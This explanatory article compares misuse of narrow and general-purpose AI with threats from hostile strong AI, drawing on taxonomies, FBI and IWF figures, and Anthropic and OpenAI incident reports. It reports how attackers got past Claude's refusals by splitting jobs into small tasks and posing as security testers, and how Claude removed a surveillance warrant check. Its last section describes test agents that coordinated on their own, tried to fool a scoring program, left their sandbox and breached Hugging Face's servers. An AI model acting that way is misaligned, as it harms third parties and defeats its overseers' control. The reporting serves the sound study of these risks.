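# Misuse of narrow AI, malicious strong AI, and whether a hostile superintelligence could be stopped

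## What is being compared when narrow AI misuse is set against malicious strong AI?

Arguments about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern two worries. The first is about criminals, terrorists and governments using existing AI systems to hurt others. The second is about a future AI, more capable than any human, that itself acts against humanity. People who hold the first worry often say it deserves priority because the harm has already begun. Those who hold the second reply that a hostile AI of that kind could end civilization, and some add that no army could stop it and that only a comparably powerful AI on humanity's side could. It is hard to judge between these positions because "narrow", "strong" and "malicious" each have more than one meaning in the debate.

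### Narrow, general-purpose, strong, superintelligent

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go, cloning voices or proposing new molecules. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such a system can be superhuman within its domain, and that it becomes extremely dangerous if people can get hurt in that domain. One of their examples is searching software for security holes. They add that narrow systems depend mainly on the humans who run them, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on them.

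A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a familiar example. The same model can draft a letter, write code and answer a question about chemistry.

In this debate, strong AI, which many writers now prefer to call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The term doesn't specify the AI's motives. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) imagines a neutral, peaceful android called Tóngzhì that redesigns itself, with its makers' help, until it approaches superintelligence. He writes that it could equally turn out malicious or benevolent, or (perhaps more likely) ignore biological creatures altogether.

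Philosophers also use "strong AI" in a different sense. John Searle used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program would have a mind, rather than merely simulate one. The dispute over danger doesn't depend on that thesis, because a system could plan an attack without being conscious, and consciousness would not necessarily make it dangerous.

Superintelligence is strong AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that "smarter than human" means little, since intelligence has many dimensions. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in IEEE Spectrum, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do. By Kelly's standard, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees from humans. The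 reply seems right as far as it goes, since an AI could be worse than people at some things and still win a conflict with them if it was better at whatever decided the conflict.

None of these borders is sharp. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, narrow AI differs from animal brains only in degree, since brains also combine parts that look dumb up close. Broad AI might then emerge from a lot of work on narrow AI, once engineers put the pieces together in the right way.

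### Four things that "malicious" can mean

Calling an AI danger malicious doesn't specify who wants the harm or how capable the system is. Turchin and Denkenberger base their classification roughly on these two questions. The rows of their grid give the AI's power, from narrow through "young" (somewhat above human level and improving itself) to "mature" (in control of the Earth or more). The columns give the agent responsible, with separate columns for human error, human terror, AI that does not share human values, and AI that faithfully serves malevolent people. They use these dimensions because the system's power gives a rough idea of how long there is to prepare, and the agent responsible shows whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society or the AI. A coarser version of the grid is enough here.

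| Case | Example | Who intends the harm | How capable the system is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses narrow AI | A fraudster clones a manager's voice and orders a payment | The user | Good at one task |
| A person misuses strong AI that obeys | A dictator orders an AI to find and ruin every opponent | The user | Human level or above at nearly everything |
| Someone builds a strong AI to do harm | A doomsday cult gives an AI the goal of human extinction | The builder, and then the AI | Human level or above at nearly everything |
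| A strong AI does harm as a by-product | An AI uses up what people need in order to make paperclips | Nobody | Human level or above at nearly everything |

An AI could behave much like an enemy without any malice. The standard example in the field is an AI that makes paperclips. In the version that Econlib (2016) printed, the AI does not hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer of them. It also has reason to gather resources, persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and hide its real aims until it is nearly certain to win. *Why We Need Friendly AI* adds that such an AI would correctly see that humans do not want it to take their resources, and would therefore treat them as a threat.

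Four common terms help describe the cases in the table. Malicious use is a person using an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as the fraudster and the dictator do. A hostile AI is one whose own actions work against people, either because its goal is harmful or as a by-product of another goal. Both the cult's machine and the paperclip maker are hostile in this sense. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, as the paperclip maker does. The cult's machine is not misaligned, because it does exactly what its builders wanted. A rogue AI operates outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend, whatever its goals.

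The line between misusing a strong AI and building a harmful one is less clear than the table suggests. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) counts both hacking an existing system and deliberately creating an unethical one as abuse. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives an example of a hack that produces something close to a purpose-built enemy. If an attacker flips one sign in the formula a medical AI uses to score its own success, a system meant to cure cancer may try to maximize the number of cases. The distinction still matters for defense, because removing a dictator stops him from using an obedient AI, at least until somebody else gives it orders, while arresting a cult that built a harmful AI does not stop the machine once it has its goal and is running.

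So the familiar contrast between narrow misuse and malicious strong AI compares one case with three different ones. Sam Altman separated two of the three when he helped launch OpenAI in 2015. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which he imagined a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, and saw disaster if it "goes off the rails" or if "Dr. Evil" got hold of it. An argument that works for one of these cases may fail for the other.

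### Has the misuse debate been about narrow systems?

The best-known early report on AI misuse is almost entirely about narrow AI, though not all writing on misuse is. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports the findings of an Oxford workshop and the research that followed it. It covers only technologies that were available at the time, at least as early demonstrations, or plausible within five years, and it concentrates on machine learning. It is also limited to cases in which a person or organization deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. This excludes indirect threats such as mass unemployment, as well as dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competing groups that cut corners on safety. Brundage and colleagues called the excluded threats real, important and urgent, but beyond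 the scope of their document.

The 26 experts also put the implications of human-level AI outside their primary scope, though they cited a survey in which nearly all the AI researchers expected machines eventually to surpass people at every task on the list. Even their discussion of the "medium term" stopped before the point at which AI can attack or defend without any human input. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred to malicious use in "the coming decade", twice the five years that the experts had set themselves. Those five years ended in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

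Brundage and colleagues, though, limited their scope by date rather than by type of AI, and they mostly covered narrow systems because most existing systems were narrow. In one paragraph of their conclusion, they look beyond that limit to highly capable systems that take little expertise to develop or deploy and have a "just add your own goals" property. These are the obedient strong AI in the table. Depending on whom they served, such systems might do damage of unprecedented type and scale in some domains.

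Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the 26 authors, had used a shorter version of the phrase in his 2015 taxonomy, which mentions off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture. He used the longer wording a year later in a paper with Federico Pistono. Both works explicitly discuss strong AI that someone deliberately makes malevolent.

Yampolskiy's taxonomy sorts dangerous systems by when they became dangerous, before or after deployment, and by what made them so. He allows four causes, which gives eight pathways:

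- **On purpose.** Before deployment this covers military robots, cyberweapons, software that its makers wrote for crime, and sabotage by insiders. After deployment, someone hacks a safe system, lies to it or orders it to do something dangerous.
- **By mistake.** Before deployment the trouble is a bug or a badly chosen goal; afterwards it may be a command that the system misunderstands.
- **Environment.** Developers might run an AI from an unknown source (he mentions a signal from extraterrestrials), or a cosmic ray might flip a critical bit in a machine already at work.
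- **Independently.** A system that improves itself may drift away from its rules. Since such a system keeps changing, Yampolskiy concedes that the before-and-after line blurs, and suggests drawing it at the point where the system passes human ability.

The obedient AI that a dictator misuses falls under "on purpose" after deployment, the cult's machine under "on purpose" before deployment, and the paperclip maker mostly under "by mistake". The scheme doesn't sort by capability, so a drone and a superintelligence can share a cell. Yampolskiy ranks deliberate malevolence as the most dangerous pathway and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants harm can also build in every other kind of fault. He repeats the ranking in the World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016). His argument is about how bad such a machine could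 be, not how many people would want one and be able to build it.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) divides the routes to malevolent AI into unintentional and intentional. It sets the unintentional ones aside and lists eleven kinds of actor who might take an intentional one: militaries, governments, corporations, villains bent on ruling the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, people who want to die, psychopaths in search of fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. Some of these actors would not be trying to create malevolent AI. A corporation seeking a monopoly wants an obedient tool, and someone who skips precautions to prove that AI is safe intends no harm and would more naturally be classed as making a mistake.

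They also rank ten outcomes from least to most undesirable, and admit that the order is subjective. The list starts with the seizure of resources and of political control, moves through total surveillance, enslavement and torture to the killing of all humans and the destruction of the planet or more, and ends with dangers nobody has thought of. Their definition of an unfriendly AI is also broad, and includes systems that are neutral to human needs as well as those antagonistic to humanity.

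Pistono and Yampolskiy reported that they knew of hundreds of papers on how to make a machine safe but none on how someone might design a malevolent one. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues drew a similar boundary, describing AI safety research as work on unintended harm and their own subject as intentional harm. Writers on safety mostly considered accidents in the far future, while writers on misuse mostly considered malicious uses in the next few years, so little was written about deliberate harm with strong AI.

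### What general-purpose models do to the split

Dividing AI into narrow tools now and a superintelligence later made more sense in 2018 than in 2026. Most of the misuse experts now discuss runs on general-purpose models, which are neither narrow nor superintelligent. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led a group of more than 100 experts, covers only general-purpose AI. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives the group's definition of such AI as models that can perform a wide range of tasks and are not confined to one function. Criminals actively use these systems in cyberattacks, according to the press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

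Work on terrorism shows the same shift. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that most research and commentary on what terrorists could do with generative AI has focused on large language models. This shows what experts pay attention to, not how often attacks occur. A 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for concentrating on stopping terrorists from using their products to build weapons of mass destruction, arguing that terrorists are more likely to seek help with ordinary gun and bomb attacks. The writer and the companies disagree about which weapons to focus on, but both are concerned with the misuse of general-purpose products.

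Narrow tools remain a concern. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report, says that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The figure describes what the tools could do, not how often anyone has abused them. Still, a policy that covered only chatbots would miss these tools.

General-purpose models also complicate the old division because the same model can be used to commit a crime and can cause an accident. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the three groups of risk that the experts assign to general-purpose AI: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as those on the labor market. Possible loss of control falls under malfunctions. Misuse and loss of control, once seen as a present danger from one technology and a hypothetical danger from another, are now both listed as risks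 of a single technology. Researchers who classify AI risks have adapted easily. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used Yampolskiy's taxonomy as its starting framework for sorting the causes of AI risk, and it illustrates the "on purpose, post-deployment" pathway with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain.

There is no clear line between misuse of a general-purpose model and misuse of strong AI. A fraudster who switches to the newest model each year moves from the first row of the table toward the second without changing his methods or aims. Models also improve unevenly. According to IISD, the experts' report found that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so a test for "nearly all cognitive work" would give a mixed result for some time before it gave a clear one.

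Some researchers conclude that who is involved matters more than whether a threat is labelled misuse or misalignment. The speaker in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* sees strong analogies between the technical work that the two call for, and argues that both change radically depending on the actor. Discussion of AI and bioweapons usually features terrorists with an open model, but the speaker says that most of the worst bioweapons have probably come, or would come, from militaries. This is a fair warning against treating all misuse as small. Human and machine enemies still differ, however, because deterrence, arrest and negotiation require someone to deter, arrest or bargain with.

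### Three claims

People who compare the two dangers make three separate claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

One claim is that misuse comes first. "First" may mean sooner, more likely, or more deserving of money and attention, and a risk can be one of these without being the others. Some similar claims don't involve malice. For example, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, holds that misplaced trust in narrow systems is a "much more pressing problem" than any threat to humanity from smart machines.

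Another is that conventional force could not stop a hostile superintelligence. Conventional force here means cutting power or networks, seizing or bombing hardware and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons, all of which states can already do. That claim depends largely on whether the AI has by then gained what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

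The last claim is that only a friendly superintelligence could stop a hostile one. "Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a strong AI that reliably acts for human good. "Aligned AI" is more common now, but it can also mean only that the AI does what its owner intends, and in that sense the dictator's AI is aligned. The word "only" is the most important part of the claim because it rules out other defenses. In the same 2015 interview, Altman expected many AIs together to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as decent people collectively restrain criminals. Whether any such defense could work depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

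## What harm have people done with AI so far?

Misuse of AI is already causing harm, and there are now official figures for some of it. These come mostly from victims' complaints and from AI companies that caught customers misusing their products, so they are better evidence that a kind of harm occurs than of how common it is.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with some link to AI and puts the losses at $893 million. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI had not published such a figure before, so it can't be compared with earlier years. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of the roughly one million the center received in 2025, and they accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported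 losing. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all reported losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (false payment orders) | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
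| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment scammers use general-purpose chatbots to hold text conversations with thousands of targets at once, each worded differently. They also use cloning tools, which are narrow AI, to fake videos or voices of celebrities and chief executives endorsing the scheme. The FBI does not divide the $632 million between these two uses.

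Its only loss figure specific to voice cloning is a little over $5 million, for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Criminals also use cloned voices to order payments from companies, as the fraudster in the earlier table did, so the full cost of voice cloning must be higher. Still, nothing in the official figures suggests that voice cloning is the main way AI costs people money.

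The $893 million could be too low, because victims often can't tell that a machine wrote the messages they received. The FBI compares AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams overall, and concludes from the gap that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. That doesn't follow, because many of those scams may have used no AI. The figure could also be too high, because the FBI counts the whole loss whenever a complaint contains AI-related information, even if AI only polished an email that would have worked anyway. To compare dangers, we would need to know how much less people would have lost if scammers had no AI, and nobody can work that out from complaints.

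Impostors use spoofed or cloned voices in online job interviews. The FBI thinks they generally want access to the employer's computer network rather than money, so some of the harm doesn't appear as a financial loss.

### Sexual images of children

The FBI's 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children involved total losses of less than $10,000, a figure that captures little of the harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). It placed about 2,230 of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category under UK law.

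Other measures show much slower growth. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the number of realistic AI-generated images and videos at 8,029 for 2025, a rise of 14%. If the two counts cover the same material, the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,600 as offenders moved to video. The charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records a rise from 193 to 491 in reports with realistic AI-generated imagery, each of which may cover many files. Those 491 were a tiny part of the 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery that its staff handled in 2025. All these figures depend partly on where analysts looked.

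The image and video generators that produce this material are narrow tools in the sense used here, though the charity has also found the material on AI companion sites, where people chat with artificial characters. AI's contribution is less doubtful here than in fraud, because the illegal material is the AI's output.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

The best-known demonstration of danger from a narrow scientific tool harmed no one. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company described an exercise they ran for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their model generated new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones, but they set it to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical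 warfare agents.

They made none of the molecules. The toxicity scores were predictions, and an attacker with such a list would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance and deliver it without getting caught or killed. The exercise is strong evidence that someone with the right model can misuse it in an afternoon, but weak evidence about the danger of an attack, because many poisons were already known and a lack of new designs may never have been what stopped people.

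### The espionage campaign of 2025

The use of general-purpose models in computer crime is better documented, largely because the companies that run them can see what their customers type. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

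The attackers built their system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. After a person chose a target, the system split the attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses.

Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack and to decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

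Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still picked the targets and approved the important steps, so this was malicious use of a general-purpose model, even though people didn't type most of the commands.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

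Some outside researchers did not believe the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams use to check such claims. It also acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, so it is unclear how much Claude added to the automation hackers already had. Anthropic also had something to gain, since it recommended AI for cyber defense in the same document.

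These objections weaken the 80 to 90% estimate more than the claim that the intrusions happened. Anthropic based that estimate on its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, but the organizations it notified could at least check for a break-in.

### What Anthropic has caught since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published technical traces for many of them. It found attackers in every class it investigated, from state services to individuals, using GTG-1002's working method.

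One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rework the malware until they no longer did.

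Criminals have also used AI to steal data for money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same operation, the affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

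A French-speaking activist worked alone for a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. Some of the records included people's political opinions.

The largest fraud case combined general-purpose and narrow systems. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures.

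Governments may have affected more people than any of these criminals. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform uses local models and can run without Claude.

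An organization in Iran that used Claude to analyze social media claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons, including a rocket that reached a live field test.

Anthropic's safeguards stopped some of this work. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but it refused less consistently when he split the job into small pieces. GTG-1002 had got around refusals the same way.

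Anthropic says these selected cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies attackers' activity by technique across a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of those accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

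Counting banned accounts can overstate the harm done with AI, because the tool someone made may never have worked or been used. Victims' complaints can understate it, because a company that finds its files locked has little way of knowing how the attacker wrote the software. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints that the FBI received in 2025, only 16 mentioned AI.

The harm described above came from Anthropic's less capable models. In the September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its output. The stronger safeguards on its best models may be working, or attackers may not yet have found a way to access those models. In either case, the past record is a poor guide to what someone could do with a stolen or unguarded copy of a newer model.

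In all these cases, people chose the victims or at least defined the search that found them, so attacks that AI agents began without such instructions need a separate discussion.

### Can a chatbot teach a novice laboratory work?

The worry about AI and biological weapons is mostly about harm that has not yet happened. Untrained people have so far lacked the skills to make such weapons, and a language model might provide those skills. Researchers had tested this mainly by asking models questions or having people write plans, which leaves out hands-on laboratory work.

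*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in an actual laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

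Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

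The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and about a three-in-four chance of detecting a tripling.

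The trial does rule out a large absolute effect. The team planned for about 40% of the AI group to finish, and experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 27%. Only four of 77 did, and the usual 95% interval around that result has an upper limit near 13%. So these models did not enable the typical novice to do this work within eight weeks. It is still unknown whether they doubled the number of rare novices who could, which may matter more for security because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

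AI seemed to help somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In the tasks after the first, more of the AI group reached nearly every intermediate step. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

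Participants who had AI lost confidence in its usefulness between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A real attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, and the trial's participants did none of this. But the trial may also understate how much AI could help, because participants had only eight weeks, two in five of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and newer models may be better teachers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

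They also did not study trained biologists, who were the people in the biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Several were linked to state institutions, and most hid their locations. One researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks for a project on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals, including changes that might help it spread through the air. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. The company judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical.

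In another case, someone used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defenses against the immune system.

All of this research could contribute to vaccines and early warning as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. They are better evidence that institutions with trained staff and high-containment laboratories want these models enough to disguise themselves to get them. Such users already have the hands-on skills that the Boston novices lacked, so a model doesn't have to supply them.

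### How bad could misuse get?

The recorded harm is large in total but limited in each case. People have lost savings and private data, children have suffered a new form of abuse, and dissidents face closer surveillance. No attack described above killed large numbers of people or disabled a country.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, argues that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them tactically. Strategic attacks have broad and lasting effects on a country, while tactical ones achieve more limited goals. He attributes this pattern to three constraints: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, have to work within complex secrecy rules, and lack enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to change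 all three to different degrees, mainly by easing the shortage of experts, and concludes that the strategic potential of cyberattacks will grow significantly.

One of the operations Anthropic recently disrupted was run by a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organizations. Two of its operators were undergraduates. In a single month, one of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible security flaws in network equipment, all apparently unknown to the manufacturers. A few years ago, that work would have taken a team of specialists.

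The groups still used this capacity mostly for spying, theft and extortion. The closest they came to a physical effect was a claim by the ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and even if the claim were true, a few thousand faulty chargers would be far from a strategic attack.

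Sulmeyer's other two limits may hold back some attackers much more than others. A general who plans to switch off an enemy's air defenses on a particular night needs to know that the attack will work, and an intelligence agency has to respect its own classification rules. A group that wants as much disruption as possible faces neither constraint. Its main obstacle may have been the shortage of experts, which is the limit that AI reduces most. How far the danger rises also depends on whether defenders gain as much from the same models.

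Misuse of AI in biology could do more harm. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a motivated expert with bad intentions would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, not human-level AI, to develop a new bioweapon. This is plausible, and it means the worst misuse could come before strong AI. But the article assumes such an expert without estimating how many exist or how much a model would improve their chances.

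The possibility is still worth taking seriously because an epidemic, unlike a fraud or a hacking campaign, keeps growing after the attacker stops. The bird flu viruses in Anthropic's case have killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. If someone made a version that did, the death toll would depend on the virus and the response to it, and hardly at all on the AI's capability.

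## Have AI systems attacked anyone without being told to?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organizations that nobody had told them to attack, whereas people chose the targets in the campaigns that Anthropic disrupted. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results, sometimes for days. The cases below all come from tests of models' hacking ability, in which the testers had turned off some of the safeguards that the public versions have.

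### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published in August 2026, traces it to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone and without open internet access.

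Some of the exercises are probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%) in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, study what the agents did when they got stuck. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that could not solve their task began leaving messages for one another in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts to cover the board's users. About 90% of these came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the rest came from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

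Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. Hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

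The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials for the site, and on July 11, after another breakthrough, hundreds of agents left their other projects to join the attack. METR counts roughly 700 attackers. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says they went from the first server to high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

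Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and locked the agents out on July 13. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Most of the agents had already stopped before the lockout. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them but doesn't know which.

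OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19, because of suspicious activity inside its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

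Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests two days later.

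### What the agents seemed to be after

METR's investigators could read the reasoning that the models write out before they act. They had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most new agents did. Most wrote several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program, or reach it directly | 97 |
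| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring program, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly about the scorer rather than stealing answers. OpenAI describes the same behavior as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents had both motives and METR's staff often found them hard to separate. The staff also had no time to check carefully how they had classified the agents.

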